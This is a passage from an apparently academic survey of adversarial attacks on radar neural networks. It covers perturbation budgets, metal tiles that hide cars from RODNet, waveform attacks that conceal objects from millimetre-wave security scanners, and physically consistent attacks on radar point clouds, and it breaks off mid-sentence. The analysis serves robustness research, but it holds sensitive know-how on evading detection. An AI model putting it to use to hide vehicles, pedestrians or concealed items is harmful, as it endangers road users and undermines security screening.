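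They consider the rise harmless for CFAR detection. Their strong false targets remain visible, but the CFAR threshold rises with the background, so a weak echo that had exceeded the threshold by less than 5.8 dB could disappear.

A perturbation weaker than the noise may also fail because of it. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), universal perturbations lost their effect when enough noise was added after them, while PGD perturbations for individual inputs still worked. An attack on a finished recording avoids this problem because the recording's noise is already known.

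The strictest approach allows only changes that a device or object could produce. One reason for this is that perturbations within a power limit fail if the attacker ignores how they change on the way to the receiver (Kim, 2020, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*). Limits on frequency band and duration, such as those used by Guesmi and Alouani, are a simple step in this direction.

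Bassett and colleagues go much further, but with underwater sound instead of radar. In their simulation, a loudspeaker plays a signal meant to hide a submarine from a detector that classifies spectrograms. They optimise this signal and use the wave equation to compute what reaches the detector, so every perturbed spectrogram comes from a possible sound. The attack reduced the accuracy of three image networks from 96–98 percent to between 0 and 0.125 percent. In two examples, the loudspeaker's signal had about a tenth and a twentieth of the submarine's amplitude at the source, or a PSR of roughly −20 and −26 dB.

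Physical constraints like these rule out impossible edits, but the result depends on how realistic the constraints are. Bassett and colleagues place the loudspeaker on the straight line between the submarine and the detector. They also compute a new signal for each recording using its random noise, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. They limit the signal to between 100 and 6,000 Hz, but the spectrogram ends at 3,000 Hz, so the only spectrogram frequencies this excludes are those below 100 Hz.

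Requiring a change to be physically possible also doesn't guarantee that it is small. For example, adding the sound of a second submarine would be a large change, but a possible one. Bassett and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbations, but kept them small by starting from silence and stopping soon after the classifier failed. However, only an approach based on physical possibility can accept harmless changes with a large norm, such as a person standing 13 mm further away.

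The best limit depends on the earliest point at which the attacker can change the data. If the attacker edits the finished map, a limit in decibels per cell is clear and sufficient, provided that colour pictures use only valid colours. If the attacker edits the samples, the attack should optimise the samples and limit both the energy of the changes relative to the echo under attack and the rise in the noise floor. A claim about an attack from a transmitter also needs a model of the signal's path to the receiver. Point clouds need separate limits for positions, velocities and echo strengths.

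### What makes an ε interpretable

To convert a perturbation budget into a change in echo power, readers need to know which array the budget applies to and how echo power becomes a value in that array. They need to know whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, where it begins and ends, and whether that range is the same for every recording. Yang and Yang use an 80 dB scale, which allows the conversion at least for a greyscale version of their pictures. Czerkawski and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 without stating a scale, so readers cannot convert it.

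For spectrograms, a paper should also report the window, the overlap and the number of frequencies, which together determine how many edits correspond to a signal. If the paper claims to produce a waveform, it should measure the success rate on a spectrogram recomputed from that waveform.

A budget is only an upper limit, so the actual size of the perturbations also matters. Reporting the median and maximum PSR would allow comparisons between studies that use different scales, and reporting the rise in the noise floor would show whether a simple monitor could detect the attack. Random noise under the same budget is a necessary control, as the contrast between Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues illustrates. A complete description could be as short as this example with invented results: "ε = 16/255 on a greyscale from −80 to 0 dB relative to each map's peak (5.0 dB per cell); median PSR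 in the beat signal −15 dB, maximum −9 dB; noise floor raised by 2 dB; success rate 70 percent, against 4 percent for random noise."

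## 2023–2026: Networks that detect objects or form images from dense radar tensors

A detector that reads a whole range-angle map has to find an unknown number of objects and locate each one, whereas a classifier gives one answer for each input. An attack on a detector therefore needs a different loss and a different measure of success. There is little research on attacks against radar detectors. In 2023 one group hid a car from several detectors by optimising its echoes, and in 2026 another altered the signals that a scanner uses to form an image.

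### Many candidates instead of one label

An object detector scores many candidate positions or boxes at once. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, 2020) divides the training loss into three parts: whether an object exists, where its box lies and which class it belongs to. An attack can follow the gradient of any of them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes the main outcomes for images: objects vanish, false ones appear, or real ones get the wrong label.

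The detector then discards candidates below a confidence threshold, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps only the strongest of several overlapping candidates. An attack can add a false object by raising one candidate above the threshold, but to hide a real object it must push every candidate for that object below the threshold. Suppose three neighbouring candidates for one car have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. NMS normally keeps the first. If an attack lowers only that one to 0.1, NMS keeps the second, and the detector still finds the car.

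Researchers often report average precision (AP), which is mAP for a single class. AP falls both when the detector misses objects and when it reports false ones, so a drop doesn't show which error the attack caused. Success rates are more specific, but papers define them differently. Winter and colleagues found that one attack on images requires a box overlap of 0.3 and another requires 0.5. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also varies, since some attacks apply it to the total change and others only to each step.

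Some radar detectors output points instead of boxes. *mRadNet* (2025) matches a predicted point to a true one by object location similarity:

$$\mathrm{OLS}=\exp\Big(\frac{-d^2}{2(s\kappa)^2}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the points, $s$ the object's distance from the radar and $\kappa$ a tolerance for its class. The permitted error at 20 m is four times that at 5 m. An attack that shifts every detection by the same distance could therefore count as hiding nearby objects but not distant ones.

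### A loss that hides an object

The detector of Leitgeb and colleagues gives a confidence $p_c(r,a)$ for each class $c$ in each range-angle cell. To hide an object from such a network, an attacker can minimise

$$L_{\text{hide}}(\delta)=-\sum_c\sum_{(r,a)\in R}\log\big(1-p_c(r,a;\,x+\delta)\big)$$

within the perturbation budget, where $R$ is the set of cells in which a detection would count as finding the object. The sum covers all classes because otherwise the attack might merely turn a car into a cyclist. It uses the confidences before NMS, so the attack also suppresses the candidates that NMS would have kept in reserve.

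If a sigmoid function converts a raw score $z$ into $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $z$ is $p$. This derivative is therefore largest for the most confident cells and close to zero for those the attack has already suppressed.

The set $R$ can be large. Leitgeb and colleagues train their network to produce a Gaussian bump around each object's centre, with a standard deviation of three cells. If the bump's height is 1, it exceeds 0.5 in 37 cells, and an attacker may have to suppress all of them.

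*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* uses a similar loss on detectors that read spectrograms of drones' radio transmissions. One term suppresses detections of one type of drone, and a second keeps the scores for other types unchanged. When the attacker had full access to the detector, a single waveform used for all recordings lowered the target's AP from between 0.90 and 0.98 to at most 0.08 on five detectors. The score for other drones stayed between 0.81 and 0.96, and random noise had almost no effect. On detectors left out of the optimisation, the target's AP remained between 0.33 and 0.64. These detectors process transmissions rather than radar echoes, but the experiment shows that such a loss can hide one type of object selectively.

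### TileMask: from echo amplitudes to a missed car

*RODNet* (2021) takes a sequence of range-angle maps and predicts how likely an object is at each position. Its developers report an average precision of 86 percent on CRUW, their dataset of camera and radar recordings from driving. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on RODNet that uses small metal tiles on the back of a car. The tiles were optimised in a simulation of the complete processing chain.

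They divide the car, the tiles and the surroundings into small reflecting surfaces. If surface $i$ has distance $d_i$, angle $a_i$ and echo amplitude $A_i$, the beat signal at antenna $k$ is approximately

$$s(t,k)\approx\sum_i A_i\exp\Big(-j2\pi\Big(\frac{2\gamma d_i}{c}t+\frac{k\,l\cos a_i}{\lambda}\Big)\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the slope of the chirp and $l$ the antenna spacing. The range and angle transforms that turn this signal into a range-angle map are linear, so the complex map is also a sum, $X=\sum_i A_iU_i$, where $U_i$ is the map that surface $i$ would produce alone with an amplitude of 1.

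Let $M$ be the network's confidence that the car is there. Its gradient with respect to an amplitude is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_i}=\sum_{r,a}\Big(\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\mathrm{Re}\,X}\,\mathrm{Re}\,U_i+\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\mathrm{Im}\,X}\,\mathrm{Im}\,U_i\Big).$$

The attacker computes the ordinary gradient for every cell of the map, then sums the gradients of the cells that the surface affects, weighting each by the surface's contribution to that cell. A single amplitude changes all of these cells in a fixed pattern, so the attacker cannot change them independently, as they could by editing the finished map.

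Zhu and colleagues model the amplitude of a tile's reflection, which depends on its tilt, as proportional to $\exp(-\theta^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction to the receiver, and $\sigma$ depends on the material. Gradient descent sets the tilts, but the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is close to zero when the tile reflects straight at the radar or far away from it, so a poor starting angle can leave a tile stuck. A separate step removes tiles that have little influence on the confidence.

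The paper's formulas omit interference between echoes. Surfaces whose distances from the radar differ by a quarter of a wavelength, about 1 mm, return echoes of opposite phase, which partly cancel. The simulation presumably includes this effect, since its maps had an average structural similarity of over 90 percent with measured ones.

For the digital test, Zhu and colleagues took 200 scenes from SemanticKITTI, a collection of labelled lidar scans, and treated each lidar point as a small radar reflector. They simulated a car approaching the target from 20 m to 2 m. The attack hid the target in 92 percent of frames, although the optimisation had used none of these scenes. In real drives, the same tiles hid the car in 93 percent of frames.

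These rates include frames in which RODNet would have missed the car anyway. In the eight digital scenes for which Zhu and colleagues give details, RODNet detected the car in 93 percent of frames without the attack and 8 percent with it. The attack removed about 92 percent of the detections, so excluding the frames RODNet would have missed anyway makes almost no difference.

In simulations, tiles optimised for two other sedans, an SUV and two pedestrians succeeded in 89 to 94 percent of frames. The tiles made for the original sedan hid the other two sedans in 85 and 89 percent of frames but the SUV in only 38 percent. The attack evidently depends on the pattern of reflections from a particular shape of car.

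Three other detectors were similarly vulnerable to tiles optimised against each of them, with success rates of 85 to 95 percent. Tiles optimised against RODNet succeeded against these three detectors in 50 to 72 percent of cases. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether these tests were digital or physical.

The optimisation mattered. Two metal boards with random positions and tilts had twice the area of the tiles but hid the car in only 7 percent of cases, about as often as the detector missed it without them. A gradient-free search hid it in 43 percent. Injecting a strong false echo into the received signals, a method designed to mislead simpler radar processing, hid it in 15 percent.

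The attack needed few adjustable numbers because it used only about 67 tiles, each 3 by 3 cm, covering 0.06 m² in total. However, TileMask sets no perturbation budget for the map. It penalises the tiles' area and tilt, but the tiles may still change some cells a great deal. An attacker who edits the map directly could make the same change, so the smallest successful edit is no larger than the one the tiles cause, though how much smaller is unknown.

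### Changing the signals before an image exists

Some radar systems produce an image for a person or another program to inspect. Airport scanners, for example, use millimetre waves to look for objects under clothing. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) attacked the step that forms such images.

Their scanner moves a 76–81 GHz radar over a square of 25 by 25 cm, about 23 cm from the target, and measures at 31,250 positions. At each position $\ell$, the attacker adds a copy of the radar's chirp, shifted so that it appears to come from the target's distance. The attacker chooses only its strength and phase, which form one complex weight $w_\ell$. The scanner's measurements become

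$$y=H\alpha+b+v,\qquad b_\ell=w_\ell\,e^{j2kR_\ell},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how strongly each point of the target reflects, $H$ describes the paths of the echoes, $v$ is noise, $R_\ell$ is the distance to the attacker's transmitter and $k=2\pi f_0/c$ for a chirp that starts at frequency $f_0$. If $G$ is the imaging algorithm and $I_t$ the image that the attacker wants, the attack minimises

$$\|G(y)-I_t\|_2^2+\mu\|w\|_2^2$$

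by following the gradient back through $G$. The constant $\mu$ controls how heavily the attack penalises power.

An attacker who edits the finished image can darken one pixel and leave the rest alone, but no single measurement corresponds to a pixel. For example, a toy scanner with two positions might measure the sum and the difference of two pixels. To lower the first pixel by 1 without changing the second, the attacker has to lower both measurements by 1. With 31,250 positions, the attacker has to coordinate all the weights in this way. If a learned algorithm forms the image, some images may be impossible to produce.

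Dorje and colleagues recorded real echoes and attack signals but combined them in simulation, because inexpensive radars can't synchronise accurately enough. They used ten objects with ten attack images each. In one attack the intended image was blank, which would conceal the object, and in another it showed a different object.

The budget is the attacker's power divided by the power of the scanner's signal. The table gives the average power that concealment attacks used when power was unlimited, then the results with the budget fixed at 0.1. Each pair of values gives the structural similarity (SSIM) of the attacked image to the true image, then to the image the attacker wanted. An SSIM of 1 means the images are identical. The swap values cover only the region around the object.

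| Algorithm | Power to conceal, no limit | Conceal at 0.1: true / wanted | Swap at 0.1: true / wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-projection | 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.96 |
| Light-weight imaging | 0.06 | 0.14 / 0.86 | 0.33 / 0.91 |
| Compressive sensing | 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.94 | 0.27 / 0.95 |
| Range migration | 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.79 |
| Matched filtering | 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.75 |
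| RMIST (learned) | 12.5 | 0.60 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.55 |
| Vision transformer (learned) | 1.9 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.60 |
| Deep2S (learned) | 2.2 | 0.54 / 0.09 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Deep2SP+ (learned) | 1.6 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| CV-Deep2S (learned) | 4.9 | 0.77 / 0.05 | 0.88 / 0.76 |

Dorje and colleagues conclude that the classical algorithms are highly vulnerable and the learned ones more robust. The table mostly supports this, with two exceptions. At a power ratio of 0.1, concealment against the classical range migration algorithm produces an image no more similar to the blank one than to the true one. The swap succeeds against the learned vision transformer.

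The comparison also confounds the type of algorithm with the type of data, because the three Deep2S models work only on simulated data. Even without a power limit, the SSIM to the blank image was only 0.34 for CV-Deep2S, compared with 1.00 for back-projection. A network trained to produce images of objects may be unable to produce a blank one, or the optimisation may have stopped at a local optimum.

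The power ratio of 0.06 is relative to the signal that the scanner transmits, which is stronger than the echo. Back-projection computes the image as $H^{\mathsf H}y$, where $H^{\mathsf H}$ is the conjugate transpose of $H$. To blank the image, the attack has to cancel all of the echo that contributes to it, so the added signal needs as much energy as that part of the echo. The perturbation is therefore not small relative to the echo, and the attack exploits ordinary cancellation more than any peculiarity of the algorithm. The attack also needs a very accurate phase, because an error of 5 degrees at every position would leave 0.8 percent of the echo's power.

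Random weights with ten times the scanner's power also destroyed the images. For Deep2S, they lowered the SSIM with the true image to 0.23, while the optimised concealment reached a similar 0.20 with less than a quarter of the power. Dorje and colleagues did not test random weights at a ratio of 0.1. They also measured only image similarity, so the results don't show how often a weapon detector or a human inspector would miss the object.

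### What nobody has measured on the large datasets

Searches of arXiv and the web found only one attack, TileMask, on radar segmentation or on networks trained on the public driving datasets CRUW, RADDet, CARRADA or K-Radar. The searches did not fully cover RADIal, another public driving dataset. Two other studies nearly match the search criteria.

In *AOHDL* (2024), Akhtar, Li and colleagues estimate the range and velocity of targets with networks that use range-Doppler features. An attack lowered accuracy from 99.40 to 97.52 percent, while a version trained with a generative adversarial network kept 99.10 percent. The paper lists several types of attack, including a gradient-sign formula, but labels these results only "with attack". It doesn't specify which attack was used or how large the perturbation was, so the small drop in accuracy could mean that the network is robust or that the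 attack was weak.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on the Raw Data* (2022) attacks two networks that take radar samples before any Fourier transform, neither of which has to locate objects. Its universal patches changed the output of a steering network by up to 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also lowered the accuracy of a gesture classifier from 97.0 to 16.5 percent, where guessing would give 12.5 percent.

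It remains unknown how small a digital edit can hide a pedestrian from a detector that reads a dense tensor, or whether adding a false pedestrian is easier. The answer will depend on whether the attacker edits the full tensor or the smaller input that reaches the network. According to *STAR* (2026), a K-Radar tensor has 64 Doppler, 256 range, 107 azimuth and 37 elevation cells, or about 65 million values. STAR's network receives only 138,240 values, after averaging over Doppler and cropping the scene, so an $\ell_2$ budget set for one can't be applied to the other.

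The effect of editing one Doppler cell also depends on whether the network receives the average or the maximum of the cells. With 64 cells, raising one raises the average by only a sixty-fourth as much. The network of Leitgeb and colleagues receives the maximum, which rises by the full amount when the strongest cell is raised. Lowering that cell reduces the maximum only to the value of the next strongest cell. With a maximum, it should therefore be easier to add an object than to hide one. The gradient also reaches only the strongest cell, so an attack that follows the gradient can overlook the others.

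Attacks on segmentation networks, which label every cell, also need a suitable measure of success. On CARRADA's range-angle maps, the network in *Multi-View Radar Semantic Segmentation* (2021) has an intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true areas) of 99.8 percent for background, 26.0 for pedestrians, 8.6 for cyclists and 30.7 for cars. The mean is 41.3 percent. An attack that erased every road user would lower the mean only to about 25 percent, and would barely change the background score or the share of correctly labelled cells. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* identifies the same problem with small objects in photographs and recommends also averaging the score image by image. For radar, the share of pedestrians, cyclists and cars that disappear entirely would be easier to interpret.

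## 2023–2025: Point clouds with velocity and reflection strength

A network that works on a radar point cloud receives only the cells that passed the detection threshold, each reduced to a position, a radial velocity and a radar cross-section (RCS). An attacker can alter these values, add points or delete points. The usual norms compare two arrays element by element, so they do not apply when the number of points changes. Researchers working on ordinary 3D shapes solved part of this problem in 2018, and their method is the natural starting point for radar.

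### Moving and adding points on a 3D shape

In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked PointNet, a network that classifies an unordered list of points. PointNet computes many features for each point, keeps only the highest value of each feature across all points, and bases its answer on these maxima. The points that supply the maxima are called critical points, and removing the others would not change the answer.

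The attack follows the C&W pattern with a margin of $\kappa=0$, but replaces the squared $\ell_2$ norm with a distance $D(S,S')$ between the original cloud $S$ and the altered cloud $S'$.

If the attacker only moves points, $D$ is the $\ell_2$ norm of all the displacements. For added points, Xiang and colleagues use two other measures, the Hausdorff distance $D_H$ and the Chamfer distance $D_C$:

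$$D_H=\max_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|_2^2,\qquad D_C=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|_2^2.$$

$D_H$ and $D_C$ are both computed from the squared distance between each point in the altered cloud and its nearest neighbour in the original. $D_H$ is the largest of these squared distances and $D_C$ is their average.

The attack adds single points by copying critical points in place and using the gradient to move the copies away. Copies that hardly move don't count as additions. It adds a compact cluster by starting where objects of the target class have many critical points and penalising the cluster's width. Another variant uses miniature airplanes as the clusters.

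The test objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn shapes in 40 categories. Each object had 1,024 points and fit inside a ball of radius 1. Xiang and colleagues took 25 objects from each of ten classes and tried to get each object misclassified as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 attacks.

| Edit | Targeted success | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Moving points | 100% | $\ell_2$ norm 0.30 |
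| Adding points, $D_H$ | 100% | 88 points, $D_H$ = 0.0105 |
| Adding points, $D_C$ | 100% | 51 points, $D_C$ = 0.00027 |
| Adding 1, 2 or 3 clusters | 78.8%, 98.2%, 99.3% | width 0.54, 0.31, 0.18 |
| Adding 1, 2 or 3 airplanes | 54.6%, 93.8%, 97.3% | 64 points each |

Targeted attacks exceed 99 percent only with moved points, single added points or three clusters, although the paper's summary gives that figure for all targeted attacks.

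A perturbation with a norm of 0.30, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point by about 0.009, or 1 percent of the ball's radius, which would be a little over 2 cm on a car 5 m long. The added points lay farther from the object. Because $D_H$ is a squared distance, a value of 0.0105 means the farthest one is about 0.10 from the object, or 25 cm on the same car.

Both distances are measured from the altered cloud to the original, so they ignore deletions. If the attacker only removes points, the remaining points have not moved, and $D_H$ and $D_C$ are zero no matter how many points are missing. Xiang and colleagues forbade deletion, so this did not affect their results. For radar it would be a serious gap, since deleting three or four points may erase a pedestrian.

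The altered clouds rarely fooled other networks. Moved points caused an error of any kind in 3.9 percent of cases on PointNet++, a successor of PointNet, and in 5.5 percent on a PointNet trained from a different random start. Xiang and colleagues suspect that special properties of 3D networks, such as the maxima, are the reason. A simpler explanation is the zero margin. The attack's objective doesn't reward further changes once the target class scores as high as its closest rival, so the attack leaves no room for differences between networks. However, adding three clusters, a much coarser change, fooled the retrained PointNet in 48.3 percent of cases.

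Later attacks on 3D shapes needed fewer points. *Adversarial Attacks on 3D Target Recognition Driven by Gradient Adaptive Adjustment* reports 97.69 percent success against PointNet on ModelNet40 after moving 28 points on average. Tan and Kotthaus (2023), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, often succeeded by moving a single point, chosen for its importance to the network's answer. Dropping points also became common. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) lists adding, dropping and perturbing points as the mainstream methods.

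### What is different about radar points

A radar usually returns far fewer points per object. In *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Zaumseil, Engert and colleagues (2026) attribute the small point clouds in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, to the low resolution of its production radar. A distant pedestrian may appear as only a handful of points.

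Having so few points should make a radar classifier harder to fool with tiny shifts of every point, but easier to fool by adding, deleting or strongly altering one. If an object has five points, each with two coordinates, a velocity and an RCS, the attacker can adjust 20 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a ModelNet40 shape, so there are far fewer small changes to add up. But each point matters more. In a PointNet, one of five points supplies a fifth of the maxima on average, while one of 1,024 supplies about a thousandth.

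Radar also measures position much less exactly. The 2 cm shift that was enough, on average, for a ModelNet40 shape is much smaller than a radar's range cell, which is 10 to 33 cm in the sensors described at the start. A network trained on radar data has to tolerate larger random errors than that, but tolerating random errors did not protect Czerkawski and colleagues' classifiers against PGD.

Some networks ignore small shifts because they sort the points into bins. In *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar*, Tatarchenko and Rambach (2023) count an object's points in a histogram and pass the result to a simple network. They found that this classifier copes well with measurement noise and missing attributes. If the bins have hard edges, a shift within one bin changes nothing and the gradient with respect to position is zero, so a naive gradient attack fails. An attacker could still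 search for points near an edge and push them across, or replace the hard bins with smooth ones when computing the gradient.

Zaumseil and colleagues draw the points as a top-down image of the scene, then apply dilation to enlarge each point's mark. Dilation strengthens sparse reflections and reduces the number of missed vehicles, but it would also strengthen any point an attacker adds.

Many systems merge several frames to obtain more points. *STAR* mentions a detector that first corrects the older frames for the motion of the radar's own car, which aligns stationary objects but not moving ones. With five frames 75 milliseconds apart, the points of a car driving at 15 m/s spread over an extra 4.5 m. Merging gives the attacker more points to edit, but the edits must be consistent across frames. If an object approaches at 10 m/s according to its Doppler shift, its points must come 0.75 m closer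 from one frame to the next.

### One perturbation for many movements

The earliest radar attack in this group involves human activity recognition rather than road traffic. In *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attacked two common types of network that use millimetre-wave radar for this task. Heatmap-based networks take dense maps of echo strength. Voxel-based networks start from point clouds, which software sorts into small cubes of space, called voxels, before combining successive frames into a sequence (*mmGAT*, 2026).

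The attack adds the same perturbation to every recording and tries to produce one chosen activity. This is harder than what Guesmi and Alouani attempted with their universal perturbations, which could cause any error. Xie and colleagues developed an iterative algorithm for it. In its basic form, such an algorithm lowers the loss for the target activity $t$ over many recordings $x_i$ at once:

$$v\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(v-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_v\sum_i J\big(f(x_i+v),t\big)\Big).$$

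They also considered an attacker without the network's weights. For this case, they used knowledge distillation to train a surrogate network to reproduce the target network's outputs. Because the attacker may have few recordings for training the surrogate, a generative adversarial network produces more. Ozbulak and colleagues instead trained their surrogates on labelled gestures, without querying the target. A distilled surrogate should resemble the target more closely, but the attacker must be able to submit inputs to the target and observe its outputs.

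The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 90 percent but gives no perturbation size and no separate rates for the two types of network. A longer book chapter of the same name by Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) describes white-box and black-box attacks on both types. Its abstract gives no numbers.

Judging a universal targeted attack requires knowing the size of the perturbation, because an attacker with no size limit could swamp each recording with data from the target activity and succeed almost every time. Xie names low detectability as a design aim in the dissertation *Non-Intrusive Wireless Sensing with Machine Learning*. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier attacks on wireless activity recognition for targeting the models without addressing how anyone would carry out the attacks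 physically.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack on voxels can also add fractions of points, although radars detect only whole points. Suppose a grid has 10 by 32 by 32 voxels and a frame has 50 points, so at least 99.5 percent of the voxels are empty. With a budget of 0.3, the attack can put 0.3 of a point into each of the roughly 10,000 empty voxels. If the values are plain counts, a defender can remove the entire perturbation by rounding them to whole numbers. To survive rounding, an attack must add or delete whole points.

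### R-PointNet and R-C&W

Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, adapted the approach of Xiang and colleagues to automotive radar. They modified PointNet to use radar-specific features. The resulting model, R-PointNet, classifies targets from point clouds merged over a few frames. They designed an attack on it, R-C&W, and tested both the classifier and the attack on recorded radar measurements.

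According to the abstract, "indistinguishable" perturbations can dramatically degrade classification. The abstract does not include a success rate, a perturbation size, the list of radar features, or the R-C&W formula. The result is evidence that gradient attacks work on real radar points, but it does not show how large the changes must be.

It also does not specify what the altered points are indistinguishable from. People rarely look at radar point clouds, so comparing the changes with ordinary measurement errors would be more useful than comparing them with what a person can perceive. Any C&W attack on radar points also needs a way to combine metres, metres per second and decibels into a single distance $D$.

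### A budget for one point

One solution is to divide each attribute's change by its typical measurement error. Let a point have range $r$, angle $\theta$, radial velocity $v$ and RCS $\sigma$ in decibels, with standard errors $s_r$, $s_\theta$, $s_v$ and $s_\sigma$. The attacker may then change the point by up to $k$ standard errors in each attribute:

$$\max\Big(\frac{|\Delta r|}{s_r},\ \frac{|\Delta\theta|}{s_\theta},\ \frac{|\Delta v|}{s_v},\ \frac{|\Delta\sigma|}{s_\sigma}\Big)\le k.$$

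Resolution is how close two objects can be before the radar merges them, while measurement error is how much the estimate for a single object scatters. The error is often smaller than a resolution cell because software can interpolate between neighbouring cells.

If a sensor has standard errors of 0.1 m in range and 0.5 degrees in angle, the angular error shifts a point sideways by 0.17 m at a distance of 20 m and by 0.70 m at 80 m. A fixed 1 m limit on how far an attack may move a point therefore suits neither distance. It allows a shift of ten standard errors in range at any distance, but the sideways shift it allows falls from nearly six standard errors at 20 m to 1.4 at 80 m.

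The limit on changes to RCS has to be the loosest. Zaumseil and colleagues explain that RCS fluctuates because radar signals are sensitive to phase. If many reflections of similar strength combine with random phases, the power scatters by 5.6 dB, as noise does. An attacker can then more than triple a point's RCS, or cut it to less than a third, while staying within one standard error. This gives the attacker a lot of freedom against a classifier that relies heavily on RCS.

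For an object with several points, the limit should apply to their average too. If an attacker turns nine points by 0.5 degrees in the same direction, each has moved by only one standard error. But the average of nine independent measurements has an error of just 0.17 degrees, so the object as a whole has moved by three. (Calibration errors affect all the points in the same way, so the real average is somewhat less precise.)

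### Ties between position, velocity and RCS

The attributes are also related to each other. If the radar's car drives straight ahead at speed $v_0$, a stationary object at an angle $\theta$ from the direction of travel has the radial velocity

$$v=-v_0\cos\theta,$$

where the minus sign means that it is getting closer. For RCS, the fourth-power law gives

$$\sigma=P+40\log_{10}r+C,$$

where $P$ is the received power in decibels and $C$ a constant of the sensor. If a point moves from 20 to 21 m and the received power stays the same, the inferred RCS rises by $40\log_{10}(21/20)\approx0.85$ dB.

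For example, if the car carrying the radar drives at 20 m/s, a point on a parked car 20 m away at an angle of 45 degrees has a radial velocity of −14.14 m/s. The table shows three edits to this point that a 1 m limit on position change would permit.

| Edit | Change of position | In standard errors | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the point across the line of sight, towards straight ahead | 1 m | 5.7 (angle) | velocity should now be −14.83 m/s |
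| Move the point directly away from the radar | 1 m | 10 (range) | RCS should be 0.85 dB higher |
| Change only the velocity, to −10 m/s | 0 m | 41 (velocity) | parked car drives away |

After the sideways move, software that corrects for the car's own speed would find the parked car receding at 0.69 m/s. Genuine measurements also deviate from the formula, but with the errors assumed here, the mismatch normally scatters by about 0.16 m/s, less than a quarter of that. The change of velocity is much cruder, but its size under a position norm is zero.

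The RCS constraint is much weaker. With a scatter of 5.6 dB, detecting a discrepancy of 0.85 dB with reasonable confidence would require averaging about 170 independent points. The constraint is more useful for large displacements, since doubling the distance at equal received power adds 12 dB to the RCS. Checking it also requires the received power, which some point lists omit.

Even without the received power, the detection threshold limits which combinations of RCS and distance can occur. If a sensor can barely detect an RCS of 1 m² at 50 m, an object at 100 m needs an RCS of 16 m² to be detected. A point at 100 m with an RCS of 5 m² would be suspicious, although a strong upward fluctuation could occasionally produce one.

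A similar rule applies to moving objects. All points on a rigid object that moves over a flat road satisfy

$$v_i=V_x\cos\theta_i+V_y\sin\theta_i$$

with the same two numbers $V_x$ and $V_y$, even if the object is turning. (The turning adds only motion at right angles to the line of sight, when measured about the radar's position.) Two points at different angles determine these numbers, and each further point is a test.

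Two exceptions leave room for the attacker. The first is wheel rotation, which makes the top of a tyre travel at twice the car's speed while the bottom is momentarily at rest. Zaumseil and colleagues use these wheel signatures to improve their detector, so a filter that removed every deviating velocity would also remove useful information. An attacker could therefore place inconsistent points near the wheels. The second exception is sideways motion, for which Zaumseil and colleagues note that the Doppler shift is very small. Someone crossing the road straight ahead has nearly the same radial velocity as a lamp post there, so an attacker inserting a false pedestrian at that spot only needs to give it the velocity of a stationary object.

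### How many points to add or delete

An added point has no original, so limits on the change of each attribute don't apply to it. The physical ties between attributes still apply, and the attack also needs a limit on the number of added points. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly treats moving, removing and attaching points as three separate attacks on lidar detectors, and applies an $\ell_2$ limit to the movement.

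An attacker could hide a few added points among the radar's own false alarms. A range-Doppler map of 200 by 128 cells with a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 per cell produces 2.6 false points per frame on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so three extra points would hardly stand out in the total. They would be conspicuous if they were all next to each other, because a given group of 50 cells contains a false alarm in only one frame in 200. Adjacent points would be better disguised as reflections that reach the radar by way of a wall or another car, which are more likely to form groups.

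The natural scale for deletions is how often the radar misses a genuine point. Suppose an object has five points and the radar detects each of them in 80 percent of frames. The object then loses one point per frame on average. If the losses are independent, it loses all five in about one frame out of 3,000. An attack limited to deleting one or two points would therefore stay within the ordinary losses for this object, while one that deleted all five would not.

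The limit on an attacker's changes should apply to each object separately. In a scene with 200 points, an attacker who may delete 2 percent of them can remove four, which may be every point on a pedestrian. Researchers could measure realistic limits from existing recordings. *RadarScenes* (Schumann, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), for example, contains more than four hours of data from four production radars, with individual detections of moving road users grouped and labelled by hand. Counting the points on each pedestrian or car in every frame would show how much the number normally varies.

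### Building the ties into an attack

An attack can respect the ties by construction. For a stationary point, the attacker treats the angle as adjustable and calculates the velocity from it. The gradient then has two parts:

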